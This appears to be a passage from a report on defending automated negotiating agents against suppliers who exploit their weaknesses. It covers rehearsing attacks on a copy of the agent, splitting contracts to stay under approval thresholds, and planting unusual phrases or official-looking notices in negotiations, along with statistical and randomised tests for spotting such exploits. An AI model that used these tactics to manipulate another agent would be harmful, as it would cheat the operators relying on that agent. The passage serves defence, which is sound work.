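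In a shared marketplace, these checks may be up to the platform. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems controlled by one organisation, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An agent's operator can do less alone in the second kind than in the first, and least in the third.

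Neither limit stops an attacker who practises on a copy of the agent. Keeping the agent's model and instructions secret makes the copy less accurate, and changing them from time to time makes it out of date. Both measures help less if many models share the weakness, as they do the preference for the first proposal.

Identity checks also give counterparties a reason to behave. In the theoretical model of repeated trade in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a seller damages the relationship by making offers above the buyer's reference price if the buyer can trace them to that seller. Xie also cites a field experiment in which customers who had recently paid full price for an item and were then offered deeper discounts on it placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. But those customers could see that they had overpaid. A supplier whose prices stay within the buyer's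 limits runs much less risk.

Human approval is the most common safeguard in the deployments described here. A person approves Maersk's final agreements, and the shop agent in Project Vend had to check with a person before making purchases. Pactum's customers set limits and approvals, and their buyers handle exceptions. If only deals above a certain value need approval, a counterparty can learn to stay below it. With a threshold of $50,000, a supplier might propose five contracts of $40,000 instead of one of $200,000. Approval works best against absurd deals. A reviewer would probably stop a sale at half of cost, but a price of 60 for the bicycle looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the buyer would have paid 75. Using a second AI agent as the reviewer is cheaper, but it should probably at least run on a different model, given how lenient the manager agent in Project Vend was.

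### Telling an exploit from hard bargaining

An operator can also compare its margins across counterparties, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose an automated buyer's savings vary between negotiations with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and one supplier has learned to hold them 2 points below average. After nine deals, the standard error of that supplier's average is 1 point, so the supplier would typically be two standard errors below the norm. In a pool of 2,000 suppliers with nine deals each, about 46 honest ones would be at least that far below by chance. Requiring a gap of four standard errors would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the exploiting supplier would typically need 36 deals to reach it, or nine years at four deals a year.

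Even a clear gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the supplier having higher costs, a scarce product or a good human negotiator. Those advantages would help it against any buyer, whereas an exploit should work mainly on the agent it was built for. The operator can test for an exploit by randomly assigning some of the supplier's negotiations to a human or to an agent built on a different model. If the supplier's advantage disappears in those negotiations, it probably came from a flaw in the original agent. If it remains, the supplier either is a strong bargainer or has found a tactic that works on the replacement as well.

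This test suits a marketplace that handles hundreds of negotiations with the same seller every day. A company that bargains with each supplier four times a year, and sends one negotiation in ten to a different agent, would get one comparison per supplier every two and a half years. It would do better to look for odd patterns in the transcripts across all its suppliers, such as the same unusual phrase or official-looking notice in the deals with the lowest savings. If a supplier developed its attack by negotiating with the company's live agent, the company would also have a record of the failed attempts, which are easier to spot than a thin margin, but if the supplier practised on a copy, that record would be on the supplier's own computers.
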